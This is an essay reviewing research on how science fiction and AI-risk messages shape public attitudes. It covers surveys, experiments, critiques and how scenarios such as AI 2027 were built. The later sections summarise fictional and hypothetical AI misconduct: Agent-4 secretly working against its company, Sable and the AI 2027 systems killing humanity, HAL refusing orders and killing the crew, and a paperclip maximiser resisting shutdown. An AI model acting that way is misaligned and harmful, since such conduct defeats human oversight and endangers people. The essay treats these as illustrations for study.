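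Researchers can also look for an influence by comparing people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who don't. In 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They asked 1,000 Americans what they thought of these weapons and which hit films and series on a list they had seen. Half answered the film questions first, to remind them of science fiction before they gave their views.

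Carpenter and her co-author report on the political science website Good Authority that calling the weapons "killer robots" made no significant difference to people's views, and neither did reminding them of science fiction. Carpenter had found almost no effect of such wording in an earlier test on 1,000 US citizens, which she reported on the blog Duck of Minerva. In the later study, however, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if the film questions came first. This pattern appeared only among the most devoted fans.

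The researchers chose the order of the questions, so the reminder probably did strengthen the fans' opposition. But they did not control how many films each person had seen, so the link between watching the films and opposing the weapons may have another explanation. People who distrust military machines may enjoy films that reflect their views, or something else may lead people to do both.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people love technology and 100 don't. Among the enthusiasts, 80 watch a lot of science fiction films, compared with 20 of the others. Whatever they watch, 70% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others support AI development. Of the 100 heavy viewers, 64 support it (56 enthusiasts and 8 others). Of the 100 light viewers, 46 do. Heavy viewers are therefore 18 percentage points more supportive, although the films had no effect. Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they have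 measured it, but there may be other differences they haven't thought of.

Brewer and colleagues interviewed 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, so they could compare people who had started with similar attitudes. Among such people, those who followed technology news were more supportive of AI at the second interview. Science fiction viewing predicted almost no change. On a scale from 0 to 4, the most frequent viewers moved only about 0.06 points further towards support than the least frequent viewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

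That average may combine opposite effects. More science fiction was associated with growing support for AI among people who followed technology news closely, but with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues. The researchers suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable, made the friendly robots more convincing, while conversation may have drawn attention to the menacing ones. I would not put much weight on these results, because the combinations of science fiction with news or conversation explained less than 1% of the variation in people's later attitudes, and the team had not predicted the result for conversation.

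A six-month study can also miss effects that occurred before it began. Someone who has distrusted computers since seeing *The Terminator* in 1984 would show no change between March and September 2020. People who have never seen the film may still know its plot from jokes and newspaper pictures, which would make viewers and non-viewers look alike. These studies are therefore better evidence against a large effect from a little extra viewing than against a slow effect on everyone from decades of films.

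### What happens when researchers choose the story

*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes an experiment in which 75 people interacted with Telenoid, a humanlike robot. Beforehand, each person read a short story about the robot, a factual leaflet, or nothing. Participants were assigned at random, so their prior tastes can't explain the result. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than either of the other groups did, according to a summary on the blog OnFiction (2015). Because the leaflet covered the same robot, this is fairly direct evidence that the story form had an effect, though each group had only about 25 people. The experiment measured people's feelings, and the story made them more comfortable with the robot, while critics of robot fiction usually fear the opposite effect.

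In a second experiment, reported in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students the whole of *Robot and Frank*, a film about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched a science fiction comedy without robots. Those who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of how a robot could help elderly people than the others did, by one point on a five-point scale (about 1.2 SD). The difference was almost as large two weeks later.

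This may not be learning, because the students rated their own understanding and nobody tested it. The control film had nothing to do with care robots, so a leaflet about them might have worked just as well. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* were also not significantly more willing to use such a robot. Appel and colleagues did find an indirect path, in which the film made the idea clearer, students with a clearer idea felt that the robot fitted their values better, and those students were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only the film, so the later steps are correlations, with the same problem as the surveys of viewers.

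Pictures from fiction may matter mainly when they accompany a message. In an experiment by Bingaman and co-authors, which Brewer and colleagues describe, people saw images of AI alongside a text that framed it either as social progress or as a danger out of control. Support for AI was highest when friendly robots appeared with the progress frame and lowest when menacing images, such as Skynet from the *Terminator* films, appeared with the danger frame. A newspaper that prints a picture of the Terminator above an article about AI safety may therefore strengthen the article's message.

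Fiction can also affect opinions unrelated to technology. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories in general. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics. That effect is a drawback for campaigners who want their audience to take conventional political action, such as writing to a legislator.

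None of these experiments tested whether people understood AI better. The closest evidence comes from Rapp and co-authors, whose work Appel and colleagues summarise. People used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but they did so less when the story was fantastical than when it had an ordinary setting. If this holds for AI, viewers would give more weight to an office drama's claim about how computers learn than to the same claim in a film set on a spaceship.

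### The stories that scholars miss

Even if each film has a small effect, the range of stories could limit what people think of when they hear "AI". In the summer of 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature and ethics about which AI stories dominate and which are missing (*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, 2022).

The scholars said that the common stories were about humanoid robots, superintelligence, surveillance, job losses and the big technology companies. They complained that the happy stories treat AI as a cure for everything, while the frightening ones show it overthrowing humanity or ruining individual lives. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses and about people storytellers usually leave out. One said that much of AI's benefit is in factories, farms and postal sorting, where writers and the public spend little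 time. Another, who had very poor eyesight, was looking forward to self-driving cars, though their partner hated the idea.

Chubb and colleagues conclude from interviews with 25 scholars that the dominant stories distract and mislead the public. The interviews can't establish this, because they recorded only what the scholars believe about stories and audiences, and the scholars could be wrong even where they agree. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the stories themselves. They also did not measure what audiences had learned.

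Some of the scholars' views about AI are also out of date. One scientist called the idea that AI could substitute for humans "absolute nonsense", because the systems were inflexible and could do only narrow tasks. Today's general-purpose systems don't fit that description. Several scholars considered superintelligence a matter for fiction, and a writer who followed their advice in 2020 might have dropped a subject that now deserves attention. Their case for more stories about everyday AI doesn't depend on their view of superintelligence, though.

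### Fiction as a common reference

A familiar film also gives strangers something to talk about. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2018) quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as being "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate" on the subject. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons without the films. But the films give a general, a campaigner and a voter a shared example to discuss, even if they disagree about it.

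Researchers occasionally use fiction this way among themselves. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from a leading conference on how people use computers. They found 52 that referred to science fiction in a relevant way, 21 of which named a particular work or author. One paper, on conflict between people and software agents, takes its title from the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the ship's computer, HAL, refuses an astronaut's order.

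The Royal Society recommends that scientists use well-known films to start a conversation, and then explain what is implausible about them. A film can also help with the explanation. One scientist whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed saw HAL's murders as a software error in which the system put the mission above the lives of the crew. A teacher could show the scene and ask students what HAL's designers should have told it to do. The students could then discuss how a machine can cause harm by pursuing the wrong goal, without being evil.

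## What have experiments on AI risk stories found?

Most films and novels about AI are meant to entertain, so their effects are weak evidence of how a story written as a warning would affect people. In the past few years, researchers have tested warnings about AI, usually on paid participants who read something online and answer questions immediately afterwards. Few of the texts were stories, and the rest were headlines, articles or arguments.

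### One victim or many

The closest test of the story form is an honours thesis project led by Tabi Ward, described in the forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Ward and colleagues used ChatGPT to draft short stories about AI harms such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons, then edited them for consistency. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. The researchers gave one text to each of 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia, and measured their concern about AI risks before and after.

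Every version raised concern, but the single-victim versions raised it by 0.06 points more (p = .016, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than 2 of 100 such experiments).

The p-value corresponds to a difference of about 2.4 standard errors. If roughly 900 people read each kind of story, one standard error is just under 0.05 SD, so the gap was about 0.11 SD, or less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier concern. Older research on charity found a similar average identifiable victim effect, but later replications failed to find it.

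Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and vividness accounted for 0.04 of the 0.06 points. The remaining 0.02 could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers did not vary vividness separately, and readers may call a story vivid because it alarmed them. A caption in the original post describes the single-victim stories as less vivid, but this must be a mistake. The text describes them as more vivid, and the results would fit the caption only if vivid stories made people less concerned.

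The general rise in concern is harder to interpret than the gap between versions, because everyone read a warning. People who answer the same question before and after reading an alarming text can guess what the researcher expects. Readers of both versions were under the same pressure to give the expected answer, so that pressure can't easily explain the gap.

The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. So a harm may not need to have happened to worry people, although a nerve agent is frightening enough to hold attention in any story. One reader of the post doubted that the finding applies to existential risk, because very specific scenarios about it seem to backfire.

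### A protagonist who shares the audience's doubts

In an online experiment by Igartua and co-authors (2022), 652 people watched a video testimonial by someone who was either positive or ambivalent about AI. Only people who already had positive beliefs about AI identified more with the positive protagonist, and only those with negative beliefs identified more with the ambivalent one. Identification and how much people thought about the message helped explain how this match affected their attitudes to AI and their intention to use it.

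The experiment was about accepting AI, so it does not show that a doubtful protagonist makes anyone more aware of a risk. It does suggest that a film about a worried engineer would mostly persuade people who were already uneasy. A film might avoid this if the engineer begins as an enthusiast and changes her mind, like the vaccine narrator who had once been sceptical. Igartua and co-authors did not test a character who changes.

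### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to stories of AI catastrophe because they think talk about speculative future disasters takes attention from harms that AI already causes, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. A 2023 *Nature* editorial was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar*, the editorial compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, objected that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

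The reasoning is that attention is limited and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If a legislative committee has time for one hearing on AI this year and spends it on extinction, the committee can't use that hearing to examine software that wrongly stops people's housing payments.

Price, a philosopher, replies that good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Even if Price is right about what deserves attention, the warnings could still crowd out other subjects.

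*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the US and some in the UK. Participants saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Hoes and Gilardi call these messages narratives, but they are frames rather than stories.

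Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how people who read the extinction headlines differed from the control group, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks a difference that was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without this adjustment, three or four would probably have passed the usual threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

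| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
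| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Assuming the answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, which would be typical for a five-point scale, the effect was a little over 0.2 standard deviations, large for an exposure of only five headlines.

Six of the seven figures for immediate harms are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of the six is clearly different from zero. The negative figure comes from Study 2, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051).

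Study 3 repeated the question with more people and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. The procedure differed slightly, in that people rated all the statements rather than one randomly chosen statement of each kind, as in Study 2. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale. The experiments are good evidence against a large distraction, but they don't rule out a slight one.

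In Study 3, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Human extinction would be far worse than misinformation, so they may have used the scale loosely or not pictured what the question described. This makes a fall of 0.42 points on the scale hard to interpret.

Another weakness of ratings as a test of distraction is that people don't have to choose between risks. A person can give 9 out of 10 to both extinction and job losses, whereas a foundation has to divide its money between causes. The first two studies also included a ranking, which forces a choice, and Hoes and Gilardi report that immediate harms remained people's top priorities even after they had read about existential threats. In a University of Zurich statement, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that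 public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

The experiments can't show how editors, funders and legislators respond to years of such coverage, and much of the distraction argument is about them. Researchers could study records of their decisions. The Ford Foundation, for example, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.57 million over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction filled the news. One grant proves little, since the foundation might have given more if the news had been about something else. Researchers could test the argument better by tracking many funders and newspapers before and after 2023, and comparing AI with a technology that had no such wave of warnings.

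### Longer warnings

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an experiment for a master's degree at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three full articles about AI falling into the wrong hands or getting out of control. One article focused on the danger, another on promising ways to reduce it, and the third moved from danger to hope.

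The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most. In that group, 9% called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them.

This is one of the few experiments that measured anything close to action. People who had read the frightening or the hopeful article were somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risks in the next six months, but nobody checked whether they did. Johanna also warns that the project tested too many things without firm hypotheses. With only one article for each tone, the differences may come from something other than tone.

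Effects tend to look larger in studies without a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, showed people real news items and asked them to rate their concern from 0 to 10 before and after. According to *AI X-risk in the News*, the typical reader's concern rose by more than 2.5 points after an item from *The Economist*. The extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested moved people by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, relative to a control group. The questions were different, and an article may well be more persuasive than headlines, but some of the 2.5 points probably came from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

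*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a similar test in a larger experiment, whose main finding was that describing AI in human terms made little difference to readers' views. A separate group of 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

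The first result is convincing, at least as a description of how people answered. They answered the same question before and after, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they had not. The second result is weaker because the researchers, to avoid repetition, asked different questions about safety testing before and after, in the same order for everyone. Some of the change could therefore come from the questions themselves.

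People also came away from the packet with a worse general impression of AI, but it did not clearly change what they believed about losing control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe. These readers had paid attention, since Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

### An evening at Harvard

A live event can hold people's attention for longer than a text on a screen. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard and raised objections. Questions from the audience followed.

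Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It rose most among newcomers:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
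| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The pattern among everyone else makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again.

The audience was far from typical, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book about human extinction. The comparison also leaves out half of the roughly 180 who came. There was no control group, and people answered minutes after hearing a talk by one of the researchers. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limitations, including that people may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates.

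The share of participants who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, rose from 73% to 85%. But participants didn't have to rank AI against the cost of living, so this measures support for a position more than salience.

### The outreach pilot

Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* compared a story with other kinds of warning. One hundred Americans each read one of four texts: a report that experts are worried, an explanation of why AI might take its goals too literally, an analogy in which an eight-year-old stands for humanity, or a story about a gradual loss of control. They then rated how the text had changed their concern, from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned).

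| Text | Average reading and answering time | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts' views | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Analogy with a child | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Story of gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The story scored highest on both measures. Its readers' concern was about half a point (nearly 0.5 SD) above the average for the other texts, which would be a large advantage if it were real. But only 25 people read each text, and differences at least this large among the four would arise by chance about 18% of the time if the texts had the same effect (p = .179). The story was also the longest read, so its readers may have responded to the extra time or detail.

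In Wilson's pilot, 79% of the 100 readers said they had become more worried. This result can't support Wilson's conclusion that public concern is highly tractable, because the pilot had no control text and 20 of the readers were Wilson's friends and family. The pilot also didn't measure concern beforehand, so readers had to judge their own change, and they could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" but only one of "less concerned".

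*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four informal polls by Nathan Young and a co-author. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument, and estimated it again. One of the eleven arguments was a control that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and readers rated it the third most compelling. Some of Wilson's readers might likewise have reported more concern after reading a text about music.

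The arguments in those polls had little effect on average. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3%. Whether people answered with a slider, buttons or a text box strongly affected the numbers they gave.

### Stories about the reader's own life

The newest experiments, reported in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used an AI system that asks about a person's circumstances and writes the opening of a scenario set in their life. The person continues the story, and the system suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Both experiments used risks other than AI. In the first, with 1,007 Americans, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

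The researchers compared this with reading an expert's story on the same issue and with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. They measured how close the risk felt to people's own lives and whether they supported a policy response. The effects are in SD:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
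| Closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy support | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they raised support for a policy much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less politically divisive. They had also replaced their two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive, which may explain part of the difference. In the science funding experiment, the expert's story was about a girl cured of cancer, so the two stories differed in plot as well as in whose life they described.

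It is hard to guess how AI would compare. Like satellite security, it doesn't yet divide Americans neatly by party, since half of adults agree with neither party on AI policy. But people hear about AI constantly, and the system had less effect on those who already knew the subject. Among people familiar with science funding, the system barely changed policy support. A personal story might therefore have more effect when it is about an obscure AI risk, such as an error in benefits software, than when it is about one that has been in the news for years.

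### What the experiments left out

These studies usually measure concern because doing so takes one question and a few seconds. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, a small action, but their article focuses on how people rated the risks. Campaigners have more reason to care about the petition than about the ratings. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that years of messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation.

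None of these researchers reports whether a warning left people knowing more about AI. Hou and colleagues tested comprehension, but only to exclude careless readers. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people on how the public defines AI. The institute's earlier research had found that people did not have a good grasp of what AI is or how it works, so it ran the survey to find a clear definition to use in later experiments. A similar survey after a story could show whether the audience had learned anything.

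Calibration is harder to test, especially for extinction, because nobody knows the true probability. The Harvard attendees' estimates moved further from the 5% median that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. But those researchers were not told to assume that development would proceed unimpeded, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. We can't say whether the talk made the attendees' estimates more or less accurate.

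Judging a text by whether it raises people's risk estimates can also be misleading. In the polls that included the music argument, the argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. It included experts' estimate of around 5%, which gave readers with higher estimates a reason to lower them. Those readers may have understood expert opinion better than before, even though a campaigner would count the text as a failure.

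Immediate harms would make a better test of calibration, because many of them have known rates. Researchers could repeat Ward's experiment and ask participants how often facial recognition misidentifies people. Readers of the statistical version should estimate more accurately at first, but if they forget numbers as quickly as people did in the memory experiments, they would lose much of that advantage by the next day.

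The choice of participants may also matter. Ward, Hoes and Gilardi, Hou, Wilson and Ashkinaze all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, which describes an earlier Existential Risk Observatory study by Alexia Georgiadis, pointed out that Prolific users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Some researchers correct for this by balancing their samples, as Hoes and Gilardi did for ideology and gender. It is harder to correct for participants being paid to read to the end.

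The experiments on AI warnings described here measured their effects in a single session, so how long the worry lasts is unknown. Finding out would be expensive when the effects are small. In the research on entertainment, later effects are roughly a quarter smaller than immediate ones. If the 0.11 SD advantage of Ward's single-victim stories shrank by that much over a few weeks, a researcher would need almost 5,000 people to come back and answer again to have an 80% chance of detecting what was left.

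## How do writers make a risk that has not happened concrete?

A writer whose subject is a future loss of control over AI has to invent the events, while a reporter covering a wrongly stopped housing payment can interview the tenant. The writer also has to decide how much to invent. A thought experiment may need only a machine and a goal, but a dated scenario can contain hundreds of details, many of which will turn out to be wrong.

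### The paperclip maximiser

In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, whose top goal was to make paperclips. The machine turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It has nothing against people, but in a much-repeated summary that appears in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

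The paperclip example quickly makes two points. A machine can be brilliant and still have a stupid goal, because being intelligent doesn't give it good goals. And almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make paperclips, for example, while it is off. It helps that the goal is silly, because nobody can mistake it for an evil one.

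Bostrom's example leaves out how the machine got its goal, how it became so powerful, and how likely any of this is. A reader may conclude that somebody typed a careless instruction and that a more careful one would have prevented the disaster. That is a poor picture of today's systems, which companies train on examples and scores. The companies can't look inside a system to check which goals, if any, the training has produced.

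### Parables and a takeover story

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on invented stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is fiction, according to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the book.

One of the book's main analogies is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people use contraception. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce minds that want something else, a step the paperclip story leaves out. But readers can also find parts of an analogy that don't support the argument. Transformer's *Book Review* objected that humans keep monkeys around, even though eliminating them might suit human aims better, and found no compelling explanation for this in the book.

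The second of the book's three parts is one long story, "One Extinction Scenario". In the near future, a company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable and sets it to work on a large set of maths problems. Sable ends up killing humanity with an engineered disease, which The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes as a "mega-cancer", and AI researchers are its first targets. Abstract arguments tend to leave open how a program without hands could kill anyone, and the story describes one way it could happen.

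It also commits Yudkowsky and Soares to details they don't need. For example, Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. The most powerful models did not do this when AI in Context wrote *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a 40-minute video version. The video's makers changed several such details to bring Sable closer to current systems. A reader who thinks the disease is far-fetched may also reject the argument, although the argument doesn't depend on the disease. Yudkowsky and Soares caution that the story is only an example.

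In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains the book's approach by writing that Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks people are tired of cautious, focus-grouped language and might act if someone put the case plainly. This explains the book's title better than its parables, which make the case indirectly.

Reviewers were divided on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's reviewer thought the parables often conveyed their point but were "needlessly self-referential", and quoted one that begins "Imagine, if you would — though of course nothing like this ever happened". An aside like that reminds readers that someone is trying to persuade them, which invites them to argue back. The Spectator's reviewer called the argument urgent but not well developed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses disappointment at not finding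 a detailed account of how modern AI systems work and why current safety methods are likely to fail.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* goes further and says that the book offers parables and vague theory instead of evidence. A parable can't be evidence, because its writer decides how it ends, but it can show what a claim means. The evolution analogy explains how training could go wrong, though readers still need experiments on real AI systems to judge whether it does.

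### Fiction with notes

Some writers separate the story from the explanation. *AI 2041* (2021) consists of ten short stories by the novelist Chen Qiufan, each followed by an essay by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee. In the first story, a family in Mumbai buys insurance from a company whose AI adjusts the premium to the family's behaviour. The premium rises when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste, although nobody told the system to take caste into account. Lee's essay explains how a system with a narrow goal can learn such a pattern from data.

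The political scientist P. W. Singer and the writer August Cole call their method "useful fiction." Their thriller *Burn-In* (2020) follows an FBI agent and an experimental robot through a near-future Washington. They put the technical material in endnotes that cite the real research behind the machines.

Chen could write a dramatic story because Lee would explain the technology in an essay afterwards, but readers who skip the essay get an ordinary science fiction story. Notes can also make a plot seem more credible than it is. Singer and Cole can show that each machine in a chapter has a real counterpart, but that doesn't make the chapter's events likely.

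### AI 2027

Probably the best-known scenario that puts dates on future events is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly, and Eli Lifland had a strong record as a forecaster. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI risk, Lifland explained that they wrote a scenario because people often said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out what that would look like. The team also expected a scenario to feel more real than an abstract argument, and more people to read it to the end.

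The story begins in mid-2025. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them in February 2027, and a month later OpenBrain has a system that outperforms the best human programmers. By September, a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

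At this point the reader chooses an ending. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, AI systems gradually take over the economy and the military, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain switches to a more transparent design that stays under human control.

### How the team built it

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped everything and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander, a part-time volunteer according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team credits him with the fun parts.

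They wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, so they had to choose among possibilities when nobody could know which was right. For instance, they had to give the AIs a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalled putting the chance that they had chosen the right ones at perhaps 10% or 20%.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't work either, because it makes the story unrealistically calm. Lifland's example is a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every month, but over three years there is about a 67% chance that it happens at least once. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though each one gives critics something to mock.

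The plot also made some of the numbers hard to change. The team could revise a figure for computing power fairly easily late in the process, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI by a year would have meant rewriting much of the story. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's own estimate had moved from 2027 to 2028, but the story kept the 2027 date.

They wrote the catastrophic ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. Lifland said they added the hopeful one partly to show which decisions separate success from failure, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem within a few months, but couldn't find one that seemed politically realistic. The hopeful ending they published relies on luck, and they say it is not a recommendation.

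### Who noticed, and what critics said

Lifland said the scenario drew a larger response than the team expected, around the 90th percentile of what he had thought possible. In the week of its release, a column published in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) introduced it to newspaper readers as "a detailed fictional scenario". The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio recommended it, and in May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat questioned Kokotajlo about it at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

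None of this shows what readers learned. Lifland believes that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* understand the danger more clearly than those who came by other routes, but this is his impression. He was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, even though the team offered prizes for them.

The most detailed criticism concerned the statistical model behind the dates. A critic writing as titotal found faults in it, and Peter Johnson pointed out problems privately. Lifland accepted some of the technical objections and told AXRP that the team had adjusted the model, but he rejected titotal's broader doubts about whether such exercises are worth doing. In July 2025, the team reported that its updates had made the model's date for a superhuman programmer about 1.5 years later.

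Publishing the model let critics find its errors, and nobody can check Sable that way. But people who read only the story could not tell which events depended on the faulty part.

### How the dates moved

Many readers took the title to mean that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The team meant that 2027 was the most likely single year, a much weaker claim. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has only a 30% chance of happening by the end of that year. The total passes 50% during 2029, so 2029 is the median.

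The table shows the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Most of the figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

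| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the forecast dates moved later, the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The team complained that this and other reports exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The complaint is fair, but the team had chosen a title that, as Lifland acknowledges, made people focus on the date more than they had anticipated. In November 2025 the team added a note about it to the top of the page.

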